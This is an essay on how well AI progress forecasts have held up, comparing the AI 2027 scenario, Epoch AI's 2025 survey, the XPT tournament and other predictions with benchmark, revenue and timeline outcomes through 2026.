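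The scenario's forecasts hold up better on other measures from 2026. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue during the year. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts Anthropic at $47 billion in May and says that OpenAI and Anthropic were on track for more than $200 billion together by December, which would put at least one of them above $100 billion. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders writes that revenue has moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuation is now about on track.

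In the scenario, AI also makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR estimates a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which Zvi considers several months ahead of the scenario. The comparison is loose, because METR's figure includes causes other than AI. On the simple reading used earlier, AI itself multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.6. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

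The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but they were grading their own predictions, and some, such as agents being "impressive in theory" but unreliable, can be graded leniently. They also record some failures, such as predicting that the leading company would be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, when they now estimate a lead of 0 to 2 months.

A detailed scenario also differs from a median forecast. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they *began* writing. He adds that specific details make a scenario less likely to be right but give people something definite to discuss.

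### Benchmarks, revenue and public opinion in 2025

In a larger test, 421 survey respondents forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. In the last column of the table, 100% means the actual gain equalled the forecast gain.

| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Result | Actual gain as a share of forecast |
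|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
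| Americans who call technology the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The forecasters were close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. On Cybench, some relied on their sense that the tasks were hard instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in cybersecurity.

Part of the revenue miss came from an outdated starting value. Revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected it to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold. Even these forecasters, who were unusually optimistic about the pace of AI, underestimated its growth.

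The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three levels rose. A Brier score is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The medians scored 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the forecasters were less successful here than on benchmarks.

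Half of the respondents expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected such machines later were slightly more accurate on the survey, but the difference was not significant. The lack of a clear difference makes sense if people who expect these machines late often do so because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards them, since they could forecast benchmarks accurately and still give a late date.

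### Forecasts of slow progress

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted long-term risks. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so one surprise doesn't prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated.

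Forecasters can also underestimate progress by measuring the wrong thing. Another comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's review of an earlier forecast by Cotra, which estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need. She was close on spending and on the price of computation, but assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30% a year when it grew by about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a fourfold and a 243-fold improvement. Her 30% figure came mainly from progress in matching the performance of AlexNet, an old image-recognition system. That was already an easy task, and efficiency improves faster on hard ones.

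More recent forecasts of a slowdown have done badly on benchmarks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* points out that Ge and colleagues' paper came out on the same day as new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought making them work would take a decade. Two months later, he described them as a powerful alien tool. Wiblin was cautious in January 2026 because he thought much of the progress in 2025 came from models using more computing power on each answer, which would eventually make them more expensive than people. He has largely withdrawn this argument because an analysis of METR's tasks found that successful AI runs still cost about 3% as much as human work.

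The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 can't be scored yet.

For time horizons since 2024, forecasts that extended the recent pace were the most accurate. Those that used the average pace since 2019 were too low, those that predicted a plateau were even lower, and those that predicted a sharp upward bend were too high. People who expected less than the most optimistic forecasters were right about SWE-bench, public concern, and several bold claims that weren't based on a trend. *2025 in AI predictions* rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. It also lists a false forecast, which gave a 60% chance of a model solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

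### Forecasts about work take longer to score

Benchmark results are usually available within weeks of a model's release. Revenue figures take a few months, and they measure what customers pay, not how much work AI does well. Other forecasts take decades to check, such as answers to the panel's survey question about how AI's impact in 2040 will compare with that of electricity or agriculture. The forecasts scored so far are therefore mostly about the things AI does best, and being right about them is only limited evidence that a forecaster will be right about the rest.

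Forecasts about real work also tend to be vague. In *Hurtling through 2026* (August 2026), Cotra scored ten qualitative predictions she had made in January. One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a run of new theorems, she at first concluded that she had been wrong, but when she looked more closely, she found the result more ambiguous.

Experiments in which an AI runs a whole business could provide clearer tests. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that an AI manages. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Many cafés run by people fail too. A forecast that an AI-run shop will make a profit by a given date would be easy to score and would test the kind of work that METR's tasks leave out. Wiblin says a profit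 would be a big reason to think AGI is close.

### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published in August, moved both medians slightly earlier. The group's original model had relied on METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would automate coding, and the update added evidence from revenue and from how much AI speeds up researchers. After METR's study of Anthropic in November, the group's forecasters came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

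The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has changed its forecasts less. On a ten-point scale of technological impact, where 8 is the "technology of the century", the experts' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 in mid-2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages cover the 264 people who answered both times.

The panel's dates for AGI remain much later than the AI Futures Project's. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. The superforecasters' equivalent date is 2047. The experts' unconditional median is later than 2050, because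 a 50% chance overall corresponds to a 62.5% chance under that condition (50% divided by 80%). Interpolating between their conditional median of 2050 and their conditional 75% date of 2065 gives about 2057.

*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reports that about 2,000 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. Those forecasts date from February, before Mythos Preview, Astra and METR's study of Anthropic, and they use a different definition of AGI from the panel's.

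Wiblin moved his own dates about a year earlier in the first half of 2026. He cites revenue, the lower cost of running models, Anthropic's reports of faster research, the jump in capability with Mythos, and useful agents arriving earlier than he expected. Progress on METR's time-horizon chart didn't change his dates, because he had already expected the horizon to double every four months. He still thinks there is a real chance that the decisive advances will take until the mid-2030s, partly because AI remains bad at messy work. He also expects that by 2030 AI will be using so many of the world's chips that training compute can't keep growing as fast.

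Two opposing forecasts can soon be checked. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Greenblatt's reasons for doubting this. In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critic of *AI 2027* predicted that AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's study makes the critic's prediction less likely to come true, but the critic and the AI Futures Project would have to agree on how much acceleration counts as meaningful before they could check it.
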